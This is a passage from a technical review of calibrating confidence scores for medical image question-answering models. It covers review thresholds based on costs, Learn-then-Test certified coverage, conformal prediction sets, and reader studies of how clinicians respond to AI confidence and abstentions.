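On the data it was trained on, MedGemma became much better at ranking its answers, but its calibration got slightly worse. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, calibration improved greatly, accuracy hardly changed, and ranking improved on PMC-VQA but stayed near chance on MedXpertQA. The probe DualRead also lost much of its ranking ability on unfamiliar data.

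The improvement in calibration is less impressive next to the last column. Reporting 50% confidence for every answer would have given an average ECE of 0.203, compared with 0.155 for the trained model and 0.280 for the best competing method, which combines answers to several prompts. It would also have given a Brier score of 0.25 on every test set, while the trained model scored 0.111 on OmniMedVQA, 0.243 on PMC-VQA and 0.257 on MedXpertQA.

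The anchor term probably explains this pattern. In MedGemma's training, it had a weight of 0.8 and the Brier term had a weight of 0.2. With only those two terms, the best confidence for a question the model always gets right would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The alignment term can widen the range of confidence scores, but the anchor term's pull towards 50% helps most on a benchmark where accuracy is near 50%.

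Qwen2-VL did better on PMC-VQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.703 and its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.058. But on MedXpertQA its AUROC was 0.487, slightly worse than before. Without the KL term to protect it, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 points. The study does not include a recalibrated version of the original models, so it is unclear whether a Platt curve would have reduced ECE as much without any training.

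### Models that choose from a list

The probability of a written answer depends partly on its wording, so *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) has a model score the possible answers directly. The prompt lists these answers, such as "No" and "Yes" for a pleural effusion, with a marker after each. A small network computes each answer's score from the model's hidden state at its marker, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. The method can name a tissue, report whether a finding is present, count cells or estimate a measurement, as long as the possible answers can be listed, but it cannot write a report.

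Tang and Chen trained two versions of MedGemma-1.5-4B, OmniMed-Jev and a baseline that writes its answers, on the same 23,558 cases from 15 datasets. The test cases came from the same datasets. Each cell below lists the baseline first.

| Task | Test cases | Performance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an organ, tissue or disease | 200 | 64.7% / 68.9% balanced accuracy | 0.259 / 0.081 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 200 | 0.545 / 0.562 F1 | 0.298 / 0.011 |
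| Counting cells | 126 | 2.14 / 2.52 average error | 0.420 / 0.041 |
| Heart and eye measurements | 200 | 3.34 / 2.95 average error | 0.127 / 0.091 |

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, and F1 combines precision and recall. The only clear difference in performance was in counting, where the baseline did better. OmniMed-Jev was better calibrated on all four tasks.

The chest X-ray result exaggerates OmniMed-Jev's advantage in calibration. The baseline was trained to list findings, but to get a probability for each one, Tang and Chen asked it a separate yes/no question it had not been trained to answer. Its yes/no answers were right only 51.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for OmniMed-Jev, even though the two models' ordinary answers had similar F1 scores. Much of the difference in calibration could therefore come from the change in question format.

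The counting comparison has a similar flaw. In the probabilities reconstructed for the baseline, the correct count never had the highest probability, although the baseline's written answer was exactly right in 13.5% of cases.

Naming the organ, tissue or disease is a fairer test. The baseline's written answers were right in 127 of 200 cases and OmniMed-Jev's in 128, but the baseline's reconstructed first choice was right in only 110. That drop of 17 correct answers could account for up to about 0.09 of the 0.18 difference in ECE, so OmniMed-Jev is probably better calibrated on this task.

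It is less clear that the new output format caused this result. OmniMed-Jev learned from 155,729 separate decisions because each X-ray had one decision for each possible finding, whereas the baseline learned from one answer per case. Tang and Chen acknowledge this. They also did not recalibrate the baseline or test either model on data from other sources.

Listing the options does not solve the problem of a missing correct answer. When Tang and Chen added a "none" option to each list, OmniMed-Jev gave "none" an average probability of 40% when its decision was right and 17% when it was wrong. A hospital that treated a high probability of "none" as a warning would mostly send correct answers for review.

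Song and colleagues' surgical model also chooses from a fixed list of answers, 279 in total. It first turns a frame from a surgical video into a scene graph, in which the nodes are instruments and organs and the links are relations such as "touching". Three smaller networks estimate uncertainty about the objects, the relations and the whole scene, and the question determines how much weight each estimate gets. If the relation is the most uncertain part, the system can withhold its answer and report that the contact between tool and tissue is ambiguous.

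This explanation could be useful to a surgeon, but calibration did not clearly improve. On 43,855 test questions, ECE was 16.97%, slightly worse than the 16.76% for MCAN, an older model that does not use a scene graph. The Brier score was slightly better, at 0.3414 against 0.3497. Accuracy was 63.58%, the highest of the models compared, but the largest gain over MCAN, on questions about relations, was only 0.92 points.

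The paper credits the final calibration layer with the largest improvement in ECE, but its results contradict this. Removing that layer lowered ECE to 16.88%, and removing any of the other parts also lowered it slightly. Unusually, the model was underconfident at the top of the scale. Answers with a confidence of about 85% were right 96.6% of the time.

All 292,363 questions in the dataset come from 16 video clips. The questions are split almost exactly 70/15/15 between training, validation and test, which suggests that frames from one clip may appear in more than one split. When Song and colleagues tested the model on scene graphs with 30% of the relation labels flipped, its ECE rose to 19.03% and its accuracy fell to 60.18%. They did not test it on another hospital's operations.

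### Local labels and repeated checks

A hospital needs its own labelled cases to recalibrate a model, but fitting the calibration curve may not take many. Byun and colleagues got most of the benefit of hallucination-aware calibration from 10 to 25 labelled answers, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200. Checking the recalibrated scores takes more labelled answers, because if 60 of 100 answers displayed at 60% confidence are right, the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

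The labelled answers should be a random sample. If a hospital reuses the cases that radiologists already review, and those are mainly low-confidence answers, it will have too few high-confidence answers to tell whether their scores are accurate.

Byun and colleagues also fitted hallucination-aware calibration on one test set and applied it to the others, and found that the choice of set made relatively little difference. That is encouraging, but all three are public sets of mostly radiology questions. A simpler correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every score, could fail on a new set. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's uncorrected agreement score averaged 95% on SLAKE and 90% on VQA-Med-2019, but its accuracy was 62% and 41%. Subtracting the 33-point gap found on SLAKE would leave the VQA-Med-2019 scores more than 15 points too high on average.

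A change in the mix of patients can cause larger errors. In the brain MRI example, if a hospital fitted its correction for Gemma-4-12B on slices of which 70% showed a lesion, then applied it to slices of which 10% did, it would display "83%" beside "yes" answers that were right only 19% of the time.

A new version of the model also needs a new calibration check, even if it is more accurate. When Tang and Chen trained OmniMed-Jev beyond the version they reported, its accuracy at naming organs, tissues and diseases rose from 64.0% to 67.5%, but its ECE rose from 0.081 to 0.131. On counting, ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.179.

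A new scanner or imaging protocol could have a similar effect by changing the images the model receives. None of these studies isolates that effect, so a hospital would have to label a new sample after the change and compare the model's accuracy on it with the displayed scores. With 100 answers in a confidence group, the hospital could detect a fall in accuracy of about ten points, but detecting a five-point fall would take nearly 400 answers.

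## Setting a threshold for accepting answers without review

Even with well-calibrated scores, a hospital has to decide how high an answer's confidence score must be to skip review, and that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would cause.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the calibrated confidence in an answer, *R* the cost of having a clinician review it, and *E* the cost of accepting a wrong answer. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, so the hospital should accept it when

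$$(1-p)E\le R,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{R}{E}$$

If a hospital would do up to 20 reviews to prevent one error, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. If it would do only two reviews to prevent a mistake about the type of scan, the threshold for that question is 50%. If it would do 200 to prevent a missed pneumothorax, the threshold is 99.5%. The hospital would therefore need different thresholds for different questions.

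The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, reviews prevent less harm, and the threshold falls from 95% to 1 − 1/(0.8 × 20), or about 94%.

The cost rule is also stricter than a limit on the average error rate, which is all that the usual statistical guarantees cover. Suppose a hospital accepts 50 answers with 99% confidence and 50 with 91%. On average 5% of them are wrong, which meets a 5% limit. But each of the less confident answers has an expected cost of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 reviews, which is more than the one review needed to check it.

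Even the most confident answers from current models can, on average, be too inaccurate to accept without review. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical image model that scores every possible answer. Its accuracy was 62.33% on all 36,286 test cases and 92.67% on the 14.4% where it was most confident. If one error is as bad as 20 extra reviews, accepting that confident group unreviewed would be as bad as about 1.5 extra reviews per answer, so reviewing the whole group would be better.

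### Why a threshold that worked on past cases can fail

Choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit on a labeled set of past answers doesn't ensure that the true error rate is within the limit. If the limit is 20% and exactly 20% of the accepted answers in that set were wrong, the true error rate is about as likely to be above 20% as below it. Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because the lowest one that passes may have passed by luck.

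Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds this way for a 20% error limit and applied them to new questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 409 of 778 cases, and in 350 of 514 cases when the limit was 10%. A fixed threshold of 0.8, set without labelled answers, was also unreliable. For two of the trained probes, the error rate was above 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where the threshold accepted any answers, and it reached 72.3% in one.

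The problem also occurs outside medical imaging. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated detectors with 200 labelled cases each. Thresholds that met a 5% limit on those cases failed to meet it on new cases in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

### How Learn-then-Test adds a guarantee

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that accepts a threshold only if the labelled answers give strong evidence that its true error rate is within the limit. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied it to each model as follows:

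1. They listed 100 candidate thresholds.
2. For each one that accepted at least 30 labelled answers, they counted the errors among those answers.
3. They calculated an upper confidence limit on the true error rate.
4. They chose the lowest threshold whose upper limit was within the tolerated error rate. If no threshold passed, every answer would go to a clinician.

Certified coverage is the share of answers that such a threshold accepts. The guarantee allows a 5% chance that the chosen threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the method works whatever the quality of the underlying model. With a bad model, however, it will usually certify nothing.

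The number of labelled answers needed is easiest to calculate when none of the accepted ones is wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in *k* independent answers is 0.95 to the power *k*. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the hospital needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$0.95^k\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4$$

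It therefore needs 59 accepted answers with no errors. That is enough for a single threshold, but each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds, so with 100 of them each must pass at 0.05%:

$$k\ge\frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.95}=148.2$$

The requirement rises to 149. The same calculation for other error limits gives:

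| Error limit | Error-free answers needed, one threshold | Error-free answers needed, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

A single error among the accepted answers raises the number needed at the 5% limit from 59 to 93 when testing one threshold, and from 149 to 196 when testing 100 thresholds. These figures count only accepted answers, so if a threshold accepts a tenth of all answers, the hospital has to label about 1,490 to get 149 accepted ones. The hospital could avoid the correction for testing several thresholds by choosing one threshold with one set of labelled answers and testing only that threshold on another set.

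The figures come from the exact binomial bound. Zhou and Wang calculate that Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, would require about 1,520 labeled, error-free answers instead of 149.

The guarantee held up well in practice. In the same tests where ordinary thresholds exceeded the 20% error limit about half the time, certified thresholds exceeded it in one of 210 cases, where the error rate was 20.3%. With a 10% limit, certified thresholds stayed within it in all 34 cases. However, Learn-then-Test often found no threshold it could certify.

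### Nine scores, five models and three test sets

The main evidence on certified coverage in medical VQA is *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a June 2026 study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, earlier titled *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*. It compares nine confidence scores for answers from five general-purpose open-weight models. Four of the scores come from probes trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, so the medical questions test whether those probes work on unfamiliar images.

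The researchers used half of each test set to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. The table gives certified coverage at a 20% error limit, with one threshold for the pooled answers of all five models. The prompt ensemble averages a model's confidence over a question and ten rewordings of it.

| Score | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 11.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
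| Mean token entropy | 11.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| P(True) | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BICR | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Prompt ensemble | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-rating, SAPLMA and CCPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two token scores, which need no training, certified the most answers. None of the scores certified any answers on PathVQA, where the models were right only 39.5% of the time.

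BICR made far fewer confident errors than P(True), but it seldom gave high confidence at all. P(True) gave 41% to 45% of wrong answers a confidence above 0.8, while BICR did so for only 1% to 4%. On SLAKE, BICR scored at most 15.4% of any model's answers at 0.8 or higher. A score that is rarely high can avoid confident errors without identifying many answers that could skip review.

Rescaling P(True) on everyday photographs reduced its calibration error on GMAI-MMBench to the level of the trained probes. But the share of answers that could be accepted at 20% error remained close to zero, because rescaling did not change how the answers were ranked.

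### Training a probe on local answers

A hospital can use its labelled answers to train a probe as well as to set a threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions. Using all 1,000 to choose a threshold for the existing BICR probe gave certified coverage of 6.8% at 20% error, pooled over the five models. Training a new BICR probe on half of the questions and choosing its threshold with the other half gave 37.6%.

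Retraining InternalInspector raised its coverage from 7.7% to 18.4%. On the other two test sets, retraining used more labels but reached lower coverage. With 2,500 labelled questions, BICR's coverage rose from 0.4% to 9.3% on GMAI-MMBench and from zero to 11.4% on PathVQA.

The answers used to fit the probe must be separate from those used to set the threshold. A probe usually separates right from wrong better on the answers it was fitted to than on new ones, so a threshold chosen on those answers would be too lenient. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in medical image classification. Adapting the classifiers to local images raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points, but using the same images to set the threshold invalidated the threshold's guarantee.

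Using half the labels for Platt scaling was less effective: BICR reached 15.0% coverage on SLAKE. That gain came from putting the five models' scores on a common scale, so it would not occur with a single model.

A hospital would normally use one model, so results for individual models are more relevant to it. The table gives BICR's certified coverage at 20% error, with 1,000 labelled questions for SLAKE and 2,500 for the other two sets. Each figure is an average over five random draws of labelled questions.

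| Model | Accuracy on SLAKE | SLAKE, threshold only | SLAKE, retrained | GMAI-MMBench, retrained | PathVQA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% | 2.5% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

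The model's accuracy largely determines how many answers a hospital can accept without review. Some of the smaller averages are also unstable. For Gemma-3-27B on PathVQA, for example, at least one of the five draws certified nothing.

Labels are sometimes better used to choose the threshold than to retrain the probe. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% with the existing BICR probe. With a retrained probe, coverage was 5.1%, because retraining left only 250 questions for choosing the threshold. With 250 labelled questions or fewer, no score had any certified coverage when the models were pooled. A hospital can try both approaches on the same labels, but if it keeps whichever does better, it should account for that choice in the Bonferroni correction.

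### What a 20% error limit permits

If InternVL3.5-14B answered 100 SLAKE questions, the hospital could accept 70 without review, and up to 14 of those could be wrong under the 20% limit. By the cost rule, a 20% error rate is acceptable only if one error is no worse than the burden of five reviews. That may be true for a question about which organ an image shows, but it is hard to defend for a diagnosis.

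Stricter limits left almost no certified coverage. At 10%, no score gave any certified coverage for the five models together in the main tests. Some individual models did better on SLAKE. InternVL3.5-14B averaged 26.9% coverage after retraining, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with a threshold alone. At 5%, none of 462 combinations of score, data and model had a certified threshold.

A shortage of labels could explain the 5% result on SLAKE, where the researchers had 1,047 questions for choosing a threshold. It probably doesn't explain the result on GMAI-MMBench, where they had more than 10,000, so even the most confident answers there must have contained too many errors.

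These results could be somewhat pessimistic because the language-model judge rejected some answers that a human would accept, which lowers certified coverage. The study also excludes medical and proprietary models, which would need their own certificates.

The 20% limit also counts all errors as equally serious. To test how much this matters, Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted the question types into three levels of harm. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the SLAKE answers but only 5.3% of those BICR could accept at 20% error. When they weighted the three levels 1, 3 and 9, the maximum share BICR could accept fell from 34.6% to 19.9% of the weighted workload. On GMAI-MMBench it rose from 4.5% to 7.7%, because the models were more accurate on the high-harm questions there. A language model drafted the harm levels and no clinician checked them, so the size of these changes is only illustrative.

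### Whether the score depends on the image

A retrained probe might only learn which questions a model usually gets right. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the question's words and category, without the image, the answer or the model's internal states. It ranked answers better than the original BICR probe on all three test sets. On SLAKE, its AUROC was 0.786 and its certified coverage was 13.3%, compared with 0.695 and 6.8% for BICR.

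The retrained BICR probe did learn more than this. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.835, and adding its score to the question-only classifier improved the ranking on every test set. Combining that classifier with the original BICR score gave a similar AUROC on SLAKE, 0.813, but certified only 29.2% of answers, compared with 37.6% for the retrained probe. On GMAI-MMBench, the combination certified no answers, while the retrained probe certified 9.3%. For InternalInspector, however, combining the classifier with the original score certified more answers on SLAKE than retraining did (24.1% compared with 18.4%).

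Accepting answers to the easier kinds of question is a legitimate way to reduce review, but it does not help when a radiologist asks the same question about every image.

The researchers also tested whether confidence falls when an answer does not depend on the image. The models generally need the image, since replacing it with a black one made 60.9% of their right answers wrong. For 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions, the researchers replaced the medical image with each of three everyday photographs and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were 1.71 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a good confidence score should have been slightly lower for them.

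Only P(True) dropped clearly, by 1.36 points. SAPLMA and InternalInspector gave confidence scores about two points higher for the answers that never changed, and retraining the probes did not produce a drop either. This reverses a claim in the study's earlier version that BICR gave lower confidence scores when a model answered without using the image. The test is weak, though, because the accuracy gap was so small that even a perfectly calibrated score would hardly have changed.

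### Counting answers that are not independent

The label calculation assumes that the answers are independent. In the pooled tests, five models answered every question, and a difficult question could mislead all five. If the models always made the same mistakes, 149 error-free answers to about 30 questions would count as only about 30 independent answers. At a true error rate of 5%, 30 independent answers would all be correct 21% of the time, compared with 0.05% for 149. The error-free sample would therefore be much weaker evidence than the hospital thought.

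This is why BICR's coverage on SLAKE fell from 26.9% to 6.0% when the researchers counted questions instead of answers. On new questions, the more generous threshold gave an average error rate per question of 20.9%, above the 20% limit, while the stricter one gave 9.1%.

Questions about the same image are not independent either, and every SLAKE image in the test half also appeared in the half used to set the threshold. The certificate therefore covers only new questions about those images. When the researchers treated images as the independent units, the original BICR probe lost its certified coverage, but the retrained one still had 30.6%. A hospital that runs a single model would avoid the first problem but not this one. If it asks several questions about each patient, it should treat patients as the independent units.

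### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Learn-then-Test also assumes that the labelled and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate this assumption. In the brain MRI example, a change in lesion prevalence alone greatly altered the error rate.

Zhou and Wang set thresholds on some groups of simulated cases and tested them on others. With a 10% error limit and the exact binomial bound, the error rate exceeded the limit in 27 of 100 trials, while the guarantee allows ten in their setup. When they mixed all the groups before splitting the data, the error rate never exceeded the limit.

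On real recordings of machines, the detectors were weak and the error limit was 40%. For three of the four detectors, the thresholds let the error rate exceed that limit in 18% to 26% of trials. With one detector, nearly all of these failures came from a single type of machine that it handled badly. In a hospital, a disease or clinic missing from the labelled cases might cause similar failures.

Zhou and Wang also tried setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the failures from 27 to 1, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Labelling cases from the new group would be better where a hospital can do it.

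### Conformal sets of possible answers

Instead of accepting or withholding one answer, a hospital could display every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that, on average, they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, used the standard version on multiple-choice exam questions:

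1. For each of *m* labelled questions, the method takes the probability that the model gave to the right option and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the model considered the right option unlikely.
2. It sorts these results and finds the one at position (*m* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This is the cutoff, *q*.
3. For a new question, it includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

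Suppose a hospital labels 99 questions and the 90th smallest result, which is the cutoff, is 0.85. The method then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model looking at an X-ray assigns probabilities of 0.55 to effusion, 0.25 to pneumonia, 0.12 to a normal chest and 0.08 to pneumothorax, the set contains effusion and pneumonia.

The guarantee comes from how the results rank. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 labelled ones, its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right option.

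The method cannot make an inaccurate model informative. Mariya tested two language models with seven billion parameters on text-only questions in English and Arabic. Coverage, the share of sets containing the right option, was close to 90% in every case, but many sets listed all the options. Because those sets always contain the right option, the approximate coverage of the remaining sets can be calculated from the published averages, and the last column shows it.

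| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options included | Sets with every option | Coverage, all sets | Coverage, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56.1% | 63% | 25% | 90.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43.0% | 78% | 40% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 86% | 55% | 90.2% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 89% | 67% | 90.0% | 70% |

For Jais in Arabic, about 30% of the sets that excluded any options left out the right answer, even though exactly 90% of all sets contained it. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap between the languages may have causes other than language.

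### What an average guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average across patients, so the chance that a particular patient's set contains the correct answer may be higher or lower. The guarantee can hold even if the method works badly for one group. If 95% of patients have common conditions and coverage of 92%, while the other 5% have a rare disease and coverage of 52%, overall coverage is still 90%.

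If a hospital automatically accepts an answer whenever the set contains only one option, the guarantee does not carry over to the accepted answers. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that selecting cases breaks the exchangeability between labelled and new cases, so the selected group needs a separate method. The guarantee also assumes that the right answer is among the options, which may not be true when a doctor asks a question.

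*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami et al., 2026) tested conformal prediction on retinal photographs, using image classifiers that screen for three eye diseases. The target was for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the right answer, and 86% to 95% did. The researchers did not systematically test the size of the sets or whether they contained the right answer as often for subgroups of patients.

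In the same study, the share of cases that could skip review varied widely by disease. With thresholds chosen on the test images, the best method could accept 60.8% of glaucoma cases at an error rate of 5%, but at most 6.0% of diabetic retinopathy cases. These figures are not certified, but they suggest that a 5% limit may be achievable for some narrow screening tasks, even though no general model in *Adapt or Calibrate?* met it.

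Coverage can also fall well short of the target when there are few labelled cases. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the usual guarantee is an average over many possible sets of labelled cases, whereas a hospital will typically label one set and use it for a long time. They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. With ten labelled images, average coverage met the target, but 19% of the sets of ten gave coverage below 85%. With 200 labelled images, such large shortfalls disappeared.

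The 19% is close to what theory predicts. With ten labelled cases, the cutoff is the highest of the ten results. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of possible results, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%.

Kladny and colleagues note that their criticism does not generally apply to Learn-then-Test, which limits the chance that an unlucky set of labels will produce a bad threshold. This protection is part of the reason it needs more labels. Conformal prediction can set a cutoff for 90% coverage from nine labelled cases, while Learn-then-Test needs at least 29 accepted answers, all correct, to certify a single threshold at a 10% error limit.

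## How clinicians respond to confidence scores and abstentions

A confidence threshold determines which answers a clinician reviews, but not what the clinician sees. Suppose a model answers "no pneumothorax" with 55% confidence, which is below the threshold for skipping review. The hospital could show the radiologist the answer and the score. It could hide both, so that the radiologist reads the X-ray as if there were no model. Or it could hide the answer and display a message that the model has abstained.

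These displays could lead to different diagnoses from the same X-ray. No published trial appears to have tested any of them with a medical VQA system. The evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians assess cases with AI support, such as image classifiers, tools that mark lesions, simulated advice or a language model.

### Showing the score

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions on mammograms as benign or malignant. All the lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and biopsies had found cancer in 99 of them. The radiologists first classified each lesion from a cropped image, without any information about the patient. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced a classifier, followed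 by the classifier's answer and its certainty, and could change their own answer after each step.

Average accuracy was 75.0% with the image alone, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% with the heatmap, answer and certainty together. The gain of 2.8 percentage points over the image alone amounts to five or six more correct classifications per radiologist.

The answer and the certainty appeared together, so the study can't show how much the certainty contributed. All four radiologists said the certainty affected their willingness to change a classification, and they reported changing one when certainty reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible. Relying on certainty in this way would be risky with the VQA models that Byun and colleagues tested, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points.

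The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.0 points, but if its "± 2.3%" is the standard deviation across the four radiologists, the usual interval would run from about −0.9 to 6.5. The improvement was, however, significant in a separate test that counted individual changes of classification.

In a larger study, *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence level of simulated AI advice given to 220 physicians diagnosing chest X-rays. They found no evidence that the AI's confidence level affected how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. Those are the physicians' own ratings, so the score could still have influenced their diagnoses. Physicians put more trust in explanations of the particular case than in general ones, whether or not the advice was correct.

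*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) comes closest to testing a score from a generative model. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 synthetic breast cases, each with a language model's risk estimate. They chose the right management for 84.0% of cases when the estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it conflicted with the case.

Nearly all of that difference came from the less experienced residents. Advanced residents scored 90.7% with fitting estimates and 89.3% with conflicting ones. Judging from the published averages, the less experienced residents fell from about 77% to 45%, even though the residents as a group reported much less confidence in the conflicting estimates.

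A risk estimate differs from a confidence score, because a model can be very confident that a patient's risk is low. The result still suggests that a misleading number could do the most harm to the clinicians least able to check it.

### Confidence in wrong readings

AI support can also change how confident clinicians are in their own readings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay on 369 tooth surfaces. At least four weeks later, they reassessed the same surfaces with software that marked suspected decay. The table compares their readings with those of an expert panel.

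| Group | Sensitivity, without → with AI | Specificity, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dental students | 59% → 60% | 95% → 97% |
| General dentists | 72% → 64% | 92% → 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 78% → 70% | 91% → 94% |
| Software alone | 55% | 99% |

The dentists and radiologists became more like the software, which missed many lesions but raised few false alarms. The panel had found decay on 152 surfaces, so an eight-point fall in sensitivity means about 12 more missed lesions per reader. Only the students improved significantly on the study's main measure, which also accounted for the stage of decay.

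Self-rated confidence rose with AI in all three groups, for both right and wrong assessments. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong assessments narrowed, so confidence became a worse guide to which readings they should double-check. The session with AI always came second, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the rise.

Other studies give mixed results. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, while their classification changed in only 9.7%. The study did not include a second reading without AI, so looking at the image again may have raised confidence by itself.

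*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that primary care physicians' and medical students' average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they received made-up AI support. The confidence of the two readers in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* did not change significantly.

One possible reason for the increases is that clinicians count the same evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent.

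Suppose pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely before anyone reads an X-ray. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, and a model also outputs 80%. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the odds of pneumonia are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If both rest on the same faint shadow, the model's estimate adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who assumes independence will be too confident whenever the same shadow misleads them both.

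Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing them did not improve performance on average. They conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist read it with AI assistance.

AI support can still help overall. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI corrected residents' diagnoses for 4.1% of patients and turned right diagnoses into wrong ones for 1.5%. A good confidence display should reduce the new errors without losing the corrections, but the study did not test such a display.

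### Hiding low-confidence answers

If wrong answers mislead clinicians, a hospital could show only the answers most likely to be right. *Just how sure are you?* proposes using a medical VQA model as a second opinion that appears only when its stated confidence passes a threshold, such as 6 on a ten-point scale. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, instead use another model to select which predictions to hide, partly because a model may be less accurate for some groups of patients.

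Much of the evidence for this approach comes from retrospective simulations. Researchers take decisions that clinicians and a model made separately on the same cases, then calculate what would have happened if the model had handled some cases and the clinicians the rest.

Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used mammograms from German screening centres to simulate a system that classified those it was confident about and referred the others to a radiologist. On data from centres not involved in training, it classified 63.0% of the mammograms itself. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for radiologists alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

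A related system later went into use in Germany. It labelled mammograms that looked clearly normal, warned radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious one normal, and gave no advice on the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for breast cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) compared screening with and without the system among 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the system, so the groups may have differed, and the study doesn't show how they interpreted the absence of advice.

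Clinicians may assume that a finding is absent when the software doesn't report it. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that their readers took the tooth surfaces the software left unmarked to be healthy. A VQA system that hid its low-confidence answers could create the same problem, since a radiologist who saw no mention of a pneumothorax could not tell whether the model had ruled it out or had withheld an uncertain answer.

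### Announcing that the model abstained

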